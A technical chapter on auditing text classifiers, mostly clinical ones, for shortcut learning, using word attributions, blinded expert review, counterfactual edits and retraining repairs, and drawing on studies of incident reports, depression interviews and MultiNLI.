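Chen and colleagues' classifier of hospital safety incidents correctly assigned one report to equipment problems, and LIME highlighted "our", "handle" and "or" in that report. The researchers judged these words irrelevant, but a reviewer who saw only a list of them would need to read the sentences they came from to be sure. "Handle" can mean part of a surgical instrument, and "OR", a common abbreviation for operating room, is among the same classifier's top words for supply problems.

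Two graduate students in human factors then reviewed the highlighted words in all 126 test reports. For each report, they independently judged whether at least one word was relevant to the predicted type of incident, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. The classifier was right in 84% of the 93 reports with at least one relevant word and in 52% of the other 33.

Chen and colleagues suggest that staff should examine predictions more closely when the highlighted words look irrelevant. The figures support this as a way to find likely errors, but the study design explains part of the difference in error rates. The students judged whether words were relevant to the predicted type, and a report assigned to the wrong type will often contain few such words. For an audit, the 17 correct predictions without a relevant word are at least as interesting as the errors, since ordinary testing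 counts them as successes. Of the 93 reports that had relevant words, 15 were misclassified, so relevant words did not guarantee a sound decision either.

Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, used word scores to examine a far more accurate classifier. They took a version of BERT trained on clinical text and fine-tuned it to decide whether reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about faulty medical devices involved health information technology. The classifier made four apparent errors on 741 test reports, all in reports that it assigned to health information technology and the experts did not.

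LIME attributed one error mainly to "handpiece", a word that the classifier had learned to associate with information technology. In another, "numbers", "34" and "various" led the classifier to put a report about a medication container in the wrong class. In the other two cases, the experts had made the error. One report described a communication fault that mixed up images, and the other described a system that froze while acquiring images. Words such as "images" and "system" had led the classifier to the right answer.

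Half of the apparent errors were therefore wrong labels, and correcting them would raise the classifier's accuracy from 99.46% to 99.73%. This correction is one-sided, because the team discusses only reports on which the classifier and the experts disagreed. If the classifier had learned a mistake that the experts made consistently, both would give the same wrong label, and the classifier's answer would count as correct. An auditor should also have experts reread a sample of the reports on which they and the classifier agreed.

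The terms with high average scores for information technology also included "itrak" and "centricity", which appear to be product names. They are reasonable proxies in this dataset, whose reports all date from January 2008 to June 2010. A classifier that depends on them may not recognise the same fault in a newer product.

### Notes that already contain the decision

In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Bow and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. For patients who did go home the next day, they used only notes from the day of surgery. Despite this filter, words about discharge repeatedly had some of the highest SHAP values for a positive prediction.

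A note's date is therefore not enough to show that its contents are suitable for a forecast. Staff may record a discharge plan before carrying it out. Whether a classifier should use this plan depends on the forecast's purpose. A bed manager may be satisfied with a forecast that collects many doctors' plans, but a doctor who wants help making the plan gains nothing from a system that repeats it.

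The team masked the high-scoring discharge terms and retrained the model. With notes as the only input, the AUROC for telling the two groups of patients apart fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The model found 57% of next-day discharges, down from 68%. Its probabilities became more accurate, with the mean squared error falling from 0.09 to 0.07.

The effect looked much larger when the researchers combined the notes with other patient data. Before the masking, one model found 51 of 70 next-day discharges. Afterwards, three of the four models predicted none. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the masking, but the two sets of results don't seem to come from comparable data. Before the masking, 22% of the patients went home the next day. Afterwards, a model that predicted no discharges was correct for 96% of patients, so only about 4% can have gone home. A model is much less likely to predict such a rare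 event, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this rarity from the effect of masking.

The rule for selecting notes may also leak the answer through phrases that no list of discharge words would catch. For patients who stayed longer, the team excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards, so a patient who went home on day five could contribute a note from day three. A phrase such as "postoperative day 3" would then reveal that the patient had not gone home on day one. The phrase would look harmless on a list of terms, but an expert who knew when the prediction was meant to be made could recognise the problem at once.

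### Depression detectors and the interviewer's questions

Some terms look like sound medical evidence only if one ignores who said them. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that detect depression from interview transcripts. The interviewer is Ellie, an animated character controlled by a person who chooses what she says from 191 fixed prompts. Several earlier studies had reported better results when classifiers used Ellie's prompts as well as the participants' answers.

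Burdisso and colleagues used Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents, and a graph network that gives every word its own probability of indicating depression. They trained one version of each classifier on the answers alone and another on Ellie's prompts alone. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues later repeated the comparison in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), using the dataset's test interviews and ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers. The table gives F1 scores averaged over depressed and non-depressed participants.

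| Interviews | Classifier | Answers only | Interviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The words that the graph network associated with depression suggest how it could classify participants without reading their answers. In Ellie's prompts, these words were concentrated in a part of the interview about past mental health problems. When a participant reports an earlier diagnosis, Ellie asks follow-up questions, such as "do you still go to therapy now", which reveal the participant's answer. Longformer scored 0.84 when given only the second half of Ellie's prompts, where these questions mostly occur,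 and 0.60 when given only the first half.

The word "therapy" is partly a documentation artifact, because its use depends on the interviewer's script. It is also a proxy for an earlier diagnosis, which would be of little use in a tool meant to find people who have not yet been diagnosed. An expert can see these problems from the context, but might well accept "therapy" as evidence of depression after seeing it only on a list.

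The results on DAIC-WOZ vary too much to show how large the advantage is. Its development set has only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. When Watawana and colleagues retrained Longformer on Ellie's prompts, it scored 0.73 on this set instead of 0.84, and on the test set the version that read the participants' answers did clearly better. The evidence from ANDROIDS is stronger, since both classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly without reading anything the participants said.

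DAIC-WOZ also has a problem with a sensitive attribute, gender. Burdisso and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bailey and Plumbley, which found that gender bias in the dataset had inflated reported results. An auditor of a depression detector should therefore check gendered terms separately, even if they rank below words such as "therapy".

### Expert annotations as a yardstick

Reviewing terms by hand takes time, so some researchers compare word scores with human rationales, which are passages that people have already marked as the reasons for a label. The ERASER benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues includes human rationales for several tasks. MDACE covers clinical coding, with hospital records in which professional coders marked the text that supports each billing code.

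A simple comparison treats the marked tokens as the correct answer. Suppose a coder marked eight tokens and six of them are among a method's ten highest scores. Precision is 6/10, recall is 6/8, and the F1 score, which combines them, is 0.67. An auditor can compute this for thousands of documents without further work from the experts.

Comparing the top terms with those marked by experts measures how plausible the explanation is. For example, a classifier might recognise a cancer by the name of a laboratory, in a report where the coder marked "adenocarcinoma". A faithful method would rank the laboratory first, and its top word would get an F1 score of 0, while a method that wrongly ranked "adenocarcinoma" first would get a score of 1. Choosing the method that agrees best with experts would therefore favour the one that fails to reveal the shortcut.

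Human rationales are more useful after an attribution method has passed a test with a planted cue. Low agreement between the rationales and the highlighted terms is then a reason to look for a shortcut, although it can have other causes. A pathology report may state the diagnosis three times, and if the coder marks only the first mention, the other two will look like errors. The classifier may also use sound evidence that the coder considered too obvious to mark. High agreement is weaker evidence, because an expert would accept "bleeding" as relevant to stomach protection even in a note where the classifier misread it.

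### A review procedure

The students who reviewed the safety reports saw which words LIME had highlighted and which answer those words were meant to explain. This makes it easy to think of a reason why a word might be relevant. A review gives better evidence if the experts commit themselves before they know what the classifier did:

1. Write down the intended use, the moment of prediction and the information available at that moment. Attach any guideline that defines the label.
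2. Ask at least two experts to list, separately, the evidence they would look for. Include evidence that requires a calculation or a comparison, such as the length of an operation.
3. Mix the classifier's top terms with randomly chosen terms of similar frequency, and shuffle them. Keep the scores and predictions hidden.
4. Show each term in at least ten passages drawn at random from the documents that contain it. Include the date, the section of the document and the speaker or author.
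5. Have each expert say whether the term counts for the label, against it or neither, and whether it would be enough by itself. The expert then assigns it to one or more of the five classes, or answers "cannot tell".
6. Save these ratings before any discussion. If the experts later agree on a class, keep the original ratings and the reason for the change.
7. Reveal the scores with their signs. Look for doubtful terms with high scores, terms whose sign contradicts the experts, and evidence from step 2 that the classifier seems to ignore.
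8. Have the experts reread the classifier's errors and a sample of its correct answers, without the existing labels, to find labelling mistakes.

The random terms in step 3 show how readily the experts accept any word as relevant. If they call 40% of the random terms relevant and 50% of the classifier's top terms, the classifier's list is hardly better than a random one.

Ten passages are enough to show common uses of a term but may miss rarer ones. If a term has a misleading use in 20% of its passages, the chance that none of the ten shows it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 20 passages, the chance falls to about 1%, so 20 is the better number for terms that could affect treatment.

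Raw agreement between experts can be misleading when most terms fall into the same class. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if both experts rated at random but kept their overall proportions. Suppose each of two experts accepts 90 of 100 terms, and they agree on 90. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the terms by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. The two students reviewing the safety reports reached a kappa of 0.83, but their question was simpler than sorting terms into five classes.

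A low kappa may mean that the instructions are unclear or that the experts disagree about what the classifier should use. A pathologist might accept "breast" as evidence for ductal carcinoma because it is usually right, while a registrar might reject it because the code should rest on the tissue description. Averaging their ratings would hide a choice that the registry has to make. The auditor should report both views and test the term by editing the text.

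## Confirming dependence by editing the text, and repairing the classifier

After the expert review, the auditor has a short list of doubtful terms. Neither the scores nor the experts' ratings prove that the classifier's answers depend on these terms, so each suspected dependence still needs testing. The auditor can start with existing documents where the term points to the wrong label, then remove or swap the term, and finally rewrite documents without the term while keeping the correct label the same.

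### Documents in which the term misleads

Suppose a hospital classifier flags notes that mention sepsis, and "anti-infection" is high on its list of terms. Correct answers on sepsis notes that contain the term reveal little, because the classifier may have used other evidence in them. Notes that contain the term but lack the sepsis label are more informative. If the classifier relies on the term, it should wrongly flag these notes more often than notes with neither.

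Say it flags 60 of 200 notes with the term but not the label (30%), and 200 of 2,000 notes with neither (10%). Over both groups it flags 260 of 2,200, or 11.8%, so the test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.118 × 0.882 × (1/200 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 8.4

This rules out chance, but not other causes. Notes about anti-infection treatment are also more likely to mention fever or low blood pressure, and the classifier may be responding to those words.

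Wrong labels can produce the same result. Suppose another 1,500 notes contain the term and should have the label, but the coders left it off 3% of them. Those 45 notes end up among the 200. If the classifier correctly flags all 45, and flags 10% of the other 155 as it does elsewhere, the total is again about 60, even though the classifier doesn't depend on the term. An auditor should therefore have experts reread the flagged notes before going further.

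In *LitGene*, Macaulay, Jararweh and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on a model that reads short descriptions of genes and predicts properties of their proteins. SHAP had ranked "transmembrane" as the strongest sign that a protein is insoluble. The researchers tested the model on 151 genes whose proteins are soluble but whose descriptions contain "membrane", and it classified 76% of them correctly. They repeated the test with 12 keywords across four tasks, and the lowest accuracy was 60%.

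They compared these figures with 0%, the score of a classifier that follows only the keyword. That standard is too easy, since a classifier could give the word far too much weight and still get most such cases right. A better comparison would be with soluble proteins whose descriptions lack the word. LitGene was right about 85% of the time overall but 76% of the time on the 151 genes, so it may depend partly on the word. It must also use other information, because a classifier that looked only for "membrane" was right 75% of the time overall.

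### Deleting, masking or swapping the term

Editing the term separates its effect from that of the accompanying words, because the fever and the low blood pressure stay in the note. The auditor runs the classifier on the original and edited notes and compares the outputs. Switching off parts of the network can also test dependence, but editing requires access only to the classifier's input and output.

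The choice of edit determines what the test measures. Deleting or masking "anti-infection" in "started anti-infection treatment" also removes the information that the treatment was for an infection. Swapping the word for "antibiotic" keeps most of that information but changes the wording. If deletion lowers the probability of sepsis but the swap does not, the classifier is probably responding to the type of treatment rather than to the word "anti-infection".

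An auditor can find natural replacements in the corpus. Wang and Culotta looked for pairs of sentences in which different words appear in similar contexts, using BERT embeddings of the five words on either side. They matched "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin", both from positive sentences. They also matched a positive sentence that begins "it's refreshing to see a movie" with a negative one that has "rare" in place of "refreshing". If the matched sentences have the same label, swapping the words is more likely to leave the correct label unchanged, although rare words often have no good match.

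Macaulay and colleagues masked "transmembrane" in every gene description, and LitGene's accuracy on the affected genes changed by only about 1.5 percentage points, so its accuracy does not depend on that word alone. The word may still strongly affect individual predictions. Related words, such as "membrane" or "transporter", can remain in a description after the masking. Accuracy also changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold, so it would not reflect a fall in the probability of "insoluble" from 0.95 to 0.70. Dependence on "transmembrane" would be easy to justify anyway, because proteins that span the cell membrane have water-repelling parts.

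Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, showed that a test that counts changed predictions can miss shortcuts when they are redundant. He trained image classifiers on pictures with eight planted shortcuts and randomised one shortcut at a time. The other seven usually kept the prediction the same, so in three of five training runs the count found no shortcuts. Measuring the change in the logit revealed all eight.

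The logit is also a safer measure than the probability when the classifier is very confident, because edits then barely change the probability. For abstentions, the auditor can measure how much the gap between the abstention logit and the runner-up's logit changes.

It helps to decide in advance how large an effect would require action. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* is a protocol for searching medical records for people with an undiagnosed connective tissue disorder. The researchers plan to mask the disorder's name and related diagnostic words, then measure what share of the flagged patients have the disorder. If that share drops substantially, for example by more than 10 percentage points with sensitivity held fixed, they will retrain the classifier on masked text. The share measured on masked text is the relevant one because undiagnosed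 patients' records won't contain the diagnosis.

### Rewriting a document without changing its label

Some suspicious patterns have no single word to delete. A classifier of sentence pairs may rely on how many words the two sentences share, for example. Even when there is one word, deleting it can change the correct label. In these cases the auditor needs a counterfactual edit, which removes the pattern and leaves the correct label the same. The effect on document j is

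Δp_j = p(associated label | edited text j) − p(associated label | original text j)

Each document serves as its own control, so differences between documents' original scores do not add noise to the result. If the changes over 100 documents have a mean of −8 points and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2 points and the paired t-statistic is −8/2 = −4.

UNMASK, the procedure that Ravuru and Srivastava used on MultiNLI, automates the work from the first suspicion to the edit:

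1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For MultiNLI it proposed 625.
2. The procedure repairs faulty code and merges near-duplicates, which left 172 patterns. A statistical filter keeps those whose link to a label also holds on separate examples, and the ten best go forward.
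3. The counter-evidence test checks whether the classifier overuses the associated label when the pattern is present and the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern. The Python code checks that it has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited text without being told the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
5. A pattern counts as confirmed if the edits lower the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average and the paired t-test gives p below 0.01.

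All ten patterns passed the counter-evidence test on both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits then confirmed nine on BERT but only six on RoBERTa, so the counter-evidence test alone would have overstated how many of the patterns RoBERTa uses. In the table, "first" and "second" refer to the two sentences of a pair, and the changes shown are for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Confirmed on |
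|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Follows | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| High overlap of the two vocabularies | Follows | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Second over 1.5 times as long as first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
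| Negation in second | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposed absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Is" or "there" in first, "no" or "none" in second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in first, "never" or "always" in second | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in first, "never" or "no" in second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

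Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the pattern in the last row, but their evidence is weak, and the pattern is better described as unconfirmed. Its average change on BERT was as large as that of several confirmed patterns. It failed the test because only 27 edited pairs were available, which gave p = 0.11. They would have needed about 120 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 1% level.

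### What can go wrong with the edits

The test's reliability depends on the edits leaving the correct label unchanged. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that had passed both automatic checks, 50 from MultiNLI and 50 from a set of online comments. The label had stayed the same in 49 of the comments and 45 of the sentence pairs. The other five sentence pairs were borderline cases in which, for instance, "never" had become "rarely". Even so, if one edit in ten makes a contradiction doubtful, and the classifier rightly lowers the probability of contradiction by 50 points in those cases, the average falls by 5 points, which would be most of the effect of the weaker contradiction patterns. But the same edits changed RoBERTa's probability by less than 3 points on three of these patterns, which suggests that faulty edits are not the main explanation for BERT's results.

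The check that negation was removed can also fail. In one pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code then reported that the second sentence contained no negation, because its list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". Edits like this make a classifier look less dependent on negation than it is.

When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the changes in the table are upper limits on each pattern's own effect. On the online comments, all ten patterns passed when removed together, but interjections no longer passed on BERT when the researchers removed one pattern at a time.

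A language model may also improve a text in ways nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with a reward model, which scores texts as a substitute for human ratings. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the initial vowel had lowered it by 2 points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors. When it rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

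To fix this, they compare the first rewrite with the second, since both have the corrections and only one has the vowel. This cancels the side effects if they are the same in both directions and don't interact with the feature under test. UNMASK compares each edited text with the original, so its estimates may include these side effects. An auditor who uses a language model to remove a laboratory's wording from pathology reports could have the same model put it back, then compare the two rewrites.

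Another control is a placebo, an edit of the same kind that should make no difference, such as swapping one neutral phrase for another. Alavi found that trivial changes to an image were not an adequate baseline, because 10 of 30 placebo edits looked like real shortcuts against that baseline, while none did when he compared them with other placebos.

The instructions can reduce side effects. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) recommends naming both the concept to change and the related concepts to hold fixed. For the sepsis notes, the prompt might tell the model to remove the treatment but keep the fever, the blood pressure and the length of the note. The auditor should not hold fixed anything that the treatment would change, unless the aim is to measure only the treatment's direct effect.

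### Why no sentiment pattern was confirmed

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews. The statistical filter selected patterns such as the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Thirteen patterns had enough examples for an edit test, and none passed. The average change was 0.3 points in one dataset and 0.7 in the other.

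They expected this result, because sentiment words express what the label records. But they go too far when they add that the classifiers have learned to ignore these correlations. The edit must preserve the sentiment, so it replaces "excellent" with other praise. A crude classifier might add 2 to the logit for every word of praise in its vocabulary. Changing "excellent" to "delightful" would then leave the logit the same, even though the classifier relies only on such words.

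When a word is direct evidence for the label, an edit that rewords it but keeps the label tests whether the classifier recognises the same evidence in different words. A change in the classifier's output close to zero suggests that it does, but doesn't show that the original word had no influence. Deleting the word would measure that influence, but might also change the correct label. The auditor can remove a laboratory's name or a film rating without altering the real evidence, so for these terms a change close to zero counts against dependence.

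In contrast to the null result, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" from the online comments lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points, although the edited comments were supposed to remain toxic. If they did, the classifier was missing hostility expressed without such insults.

### Removing terms and correcting labels

The simplest repair is to remove a confirmed shortcut from the text and retrain the classifier. Macaulay and colleagues read their gene descriptions and found that some contained publication numbers and authors' names, which were often identical for genes with similar functions. The model had used these as shortcuts, so the team deleted them from the data.

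Masking can leave a clue, because a placeholder shows that a word was removed. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease* replaced diagnostic words in children's hospital records with a placeholder, and therefore had to exclude the placeholder from the features too. SHAP scores later pointed to the text of the respiratory examination, which still contained phrases such as "wheeze present", so the researchers dropped that whole field. Dropping a field is thorough, but it also discards any findings in it that the classifier could properly have used.

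Removing a word also lowers accuracy on documents where the word pointed to the correct label, as it did in Wang and Culotta's film reviews. To check whether the repair worked, an auditor should therefore look separately at documents where the word pointed to the wrong label and those where it pointed to the right one. On sentences where it pointed to the wrong label, the gain in accuracy reached 30% for both book reviews and tweets.

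If wrong labels are the cause, correcting them comes first, because a classifier retrained by any method would otherwise learn the same mistakes. Macaulay and colleagues had solubility labels from two laboratory methods and used the label from the more accurate method whenever the two disagreed. A registry could adopt a similar rule, such as letting a second expert's reading of a report override the original code. It should apply the rule to a random sample of all reports, not only to the classifier's apparent errors.

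### Rebalancing groups and retraining the last layer

Rebalancing keeps the term in the text but breaks its link to the label. Suppose a registry has 5,000 reports in four groups:

| | Has the label | Does not have the label |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the term | 900 | 100 |
| Does not contain the term | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The label applies to 90% of the reports with the term and 25% of those without it. If the registry keeps 100 reports for each of the four combinations of term and label, both figures become 50%, and the term no longer helps to predict the label. This leaves 4,600 reports unused. The 400 that remain are often too few to train a whole network, but they can be enough to train the last layer, which only turns the network's final internal representation into logits. Retraining this layer on balanced groups while leaving everything else fixed is called deep feature reweighting.

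Retraining only the last layer works only if the network already represents the right evidence. When Alavi retrained the last layer of a pretrained image network, accuracy on the worst group of pictures reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a network without pretraining, accuracy on the worst group was 19.0% after retraining the last layer and 71.3% after retraining the whole network.

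A third option is a product of experts, in which the developer trains a small model on the shortcut patterns alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training. Because the small model already accounts for these patterns, learning them does little to reduce the main model's training loss. After training, the developer uses the main model alone.

Ravuru and Srivastava used their Python patterns to form the groups, so nobody had to label them by hand. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. The MultiNLI groups combine the three labels with the presence or absence of negation, and the comment groups combine toxic or not toxic with eight identities.

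| Repair | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | Comments, BERT | Comments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 71.3 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last layer retrained | 37.9 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole model fine-tuned on balanced groups | 68.6 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts, with extra weight for rare groups | 73.2 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 61.8 |

The ranking of the repairs reverses between the tasks. Retraining the last layer was the best repair for the comments, where it slightly beat the 70.1% an earlier study reached with hand-labelled groups, but it did great damage on MultiNLI with BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest, without testing it, that the identity words mostly push comments towards one class, which a new last layer can correct, while the MultiNLI patterns are spread over three classes in ways it cannot correct. Fine-tuning the whole model on balanced groups was never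 the best repair, but it is the only one in the table that improved all four figures by a reasonable margin without coming last on MultiNLI or falling far behind on the comments.

The weighted product of experts also did best on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell by at most 1.2 points.

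Confirming the patterns before the repair made little difference. Leaving out the one comment pattern that had failed the individual test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Still, there is little reason to correct for patterns that the edits did not confirm. When the researchers rebalanced the film reviews on unconfirmed sentiment patterns, accuracy hardly changed on the original kind of review and fell from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets.

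### Why the audit has to start again

A repair usually reduces dependence without ending it. On BERT, retraining the last layer reduced the average effect of UNMASK's edits by 62%. The product of experts reduced it by 52%, with large differences between runs. Retraining the last layer also hurt performance on MultiNLI the most, so less dependence on the shortcuts doesn't guarantee a better classifier.

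Removing one shortcut can also expose another. Suppose the real evidence in a pathology report adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct diagnosis, the laboratory's name subtracts 1.5 because the classifier associates it with a different cancer, and a template phrase adds 1.0. The total is 0.5, and the classifier is right. Removing its dependence on the template phrase lowers the total to −0.5, which makes it wrong. The total rises to 1.0 only when the registry also removes the dependence on the laboratory's name.

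Alavi proved that, in a simplified linear classifier, performance on the worst group never falls as repairs cover more shortcuts, but performance on other groups can. He observed the same pattern with bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing dependence on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Removing dependence on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on those where only the background was misleading. With both repairs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 98.2%.

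Results were similar for the online comments, where Ravuru and Srivastava compared products of experts built on UNMASK's patterns with others built on simpler lists of words and patterns. For each of the eight identities, the UNMASK version wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones.

Training on edited documents brings a further risk, because an edit that changes the correct label teaches the classifier something false. In Alavi's linear model with balanced labels, suppose the real evidence agrees with the label in a share p of cases and one unrepaired shortcut agrees in a share q. The classifier stays right in every group only while the share of bad edits is below

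(p − q) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, the limit is 5.6%. If every shortcut is repaired, the limit rises to 50%. His photographs were similarly sensitive. When the repair covered only the background, 5% of bad edits cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Ravuru and Srivastava used their edits only for testing, not for training.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that the usual tests of a repair cover only the shortcuts the developer already knows about. The auditor therefore has to repeat the old edits, compute new word scores for the repaired classifier, and build new lists, including one for abstentions. The counter-evidence test should also cover combinations of terms, since the classifier may fail on a report with two misleading terms even if it succeeds on reports with either one alone. Five terms give 32 combinations,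 and the auditor can use edited reports to test the many that are too rare in real ones.

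## Associations that word scores miss

A repaired classifier can have no suspect terms in its word scores and still rely on a shortcut that isn't a word, such as the length of a report, its layout or its author's style. An attribution method that scores words has to spread the effect of such a property over individual words, where an auditor may not recognise it.

### Overlap and word order

A classifier that reads two texts can learn a shortcut based on how they relate. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports a test of whether models assume that one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses only the other's words. This rule is right for 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data and wrong for 261. It wrongly implies that "The lawyer called the judge" follows from "The judge called the lawyer", and BERT got 0% of such swapped pairs right.

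A highlight over this pair might mark "judge", "called" and "lawyer", which an expert would accept as relevant. The scores don't show whether the classifier used the meaning of these words or only their appearance in both sentences. To test this, an auditor can replace "judge" with "senator" in both sentences, which keeps the overlap, or in only one, which reduces it. The second sentence doesn't follow from the first in any version, so if the classifier stops answering "follows" only when the overlap shrinks, it is relying on the overlap.

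Word overlap between paired sentences still helps predict labels in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a set of sentence pairs about Southeast Asian cultures and tests a rule that uses only the share of words the two sentences have in common. The rule reached a weighted F1 score of 57% before the data was filtered and 40% on the hard part of the filtered set. An auditor can run a rule like this before computing any word scores.

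Word scores also don't show whether a classifier uses word order, but shuffling the words does. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) shuffled the words in pairs from MNLI and from ANLI, a collection whose writers tried to fool strong models, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. For example, a model that scores 89% on intact pairs and 61% on shuffled ones, where chance is 33%, keeps half. Four recent open-weight language models kept 32–52% on MNLI but at most 27% on any round of ANLI.

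The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models in the study kept more of their accuracy on pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs written without its usual cues. When they removed the function words that carry those cues, the models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs without the cues. The cues are therefore enough for many correct answers when little else is left, although a model may still use the meaning of an intact pair.

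### Length, layout and style

A classifier might add 0.01 to the logit for cancer for every token in a report. "Benign breast tissue" would gain almost nothing, while a 400-token report would gain 4 points, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 98%. Deleting any one word would change the logit by only 0.01, so no word would stand out. Masking a word leaves the length unchanged, so every word would score 0. Integrated gradients with a mask baseline also misses the effect of length. An auditor can test for that effect directly by writing the length pattern as a short rule in code, as Ravuru and Srivastava did for their surface patterns.

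Layout is more visible in the scores, because brackets and line breaks are tokens. A hospital form might contain "( x ) yes - no", and a classifier could learn that patients whose notes include this form tend to be sicker. The scores would then fall on punctuation, which auditors often filter out before reading the list.

A writing style has no single token of its own. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite reviews in a formal style ("The beer exhibits remarkable equilibrium on the palate") or a casual one. Formal reviews had higher ratings in the training data. When the researchers reversed this link in a test set, the macro F1 score of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.65 to 0.40. The same model's score fell by only 0.01 when the shortcut was a set of phrases such as "honestly" and "frankly speaking", so resistance to a shortcut made of words is weak evidence of resistance to one based on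 style.

The researchers did not compute SHAP scores for the style shortcuts, but their results for synonyms show how scores shrink when many expressions carry the same association. For BERT, the average score towards the five-star class fell from 1.58 for "honestly" alone to 0.33 for 15 interchangeable phrases, a drop of almost four fifths, while BERT's loss of F1 on the reversed test set shrank by only about a third. Part of the drop in scores probably comes from splitting phrases such as "to be honest" into several tokens. A formal style involves far more than 15 expressions, so each could easily rank below the reviews' ordinary vocabulary.

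### Missing words and combinations

In the "honestly" experiment, reviews without the word were more likely to have low ratings, so a classifier could use its absence as a shortcut for predicting a low rating. The shortcut applies to the review "The mouthfeel is, in a word, awful", but the auditor can't highlight a word that isn't there. Similarly, a pathology classifier could treat the absence of "no evidence of malignancy" as a sign of cancer.

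The reports that contain the phrase can provide evidence that the classifier associates its absence with a class. In reviews with "honestly", the word's average score for the one-star class was −0.85, which suggests that leaving it out makes a one-star prediction more likely. The auditor can confirm such an association by inserting the phrase into documents that lack it, as long as the insertion doesn't change the correct label.

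Associations with combinations of words can be harder to spot. A hypothetical classifier might predict "ductal" when laboratory A uses the heading "Diagnosis" or laboratory B uses "Impression", and "lobular" for the other two pairings. If all four pairings are equally common, knowing only the laboratory or only the heading leaves the average probability of "ductal" at 0.5, while knowing both moves it to 1 or 0. If the auditor averages over the corpus to represent a missing word, each word has a Shapley value of 0.25 towards the predicted class.

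In this case, the two classes have identical lists, with both laboratories and both headings scoring 0.25. Each word appears to support both diagnoses, and neither list shows the rule that connects them. An auditor who finds a word high on the lists for competing classes should check which other words appear with it in each class.

### Shortcuts nobody has named in advance

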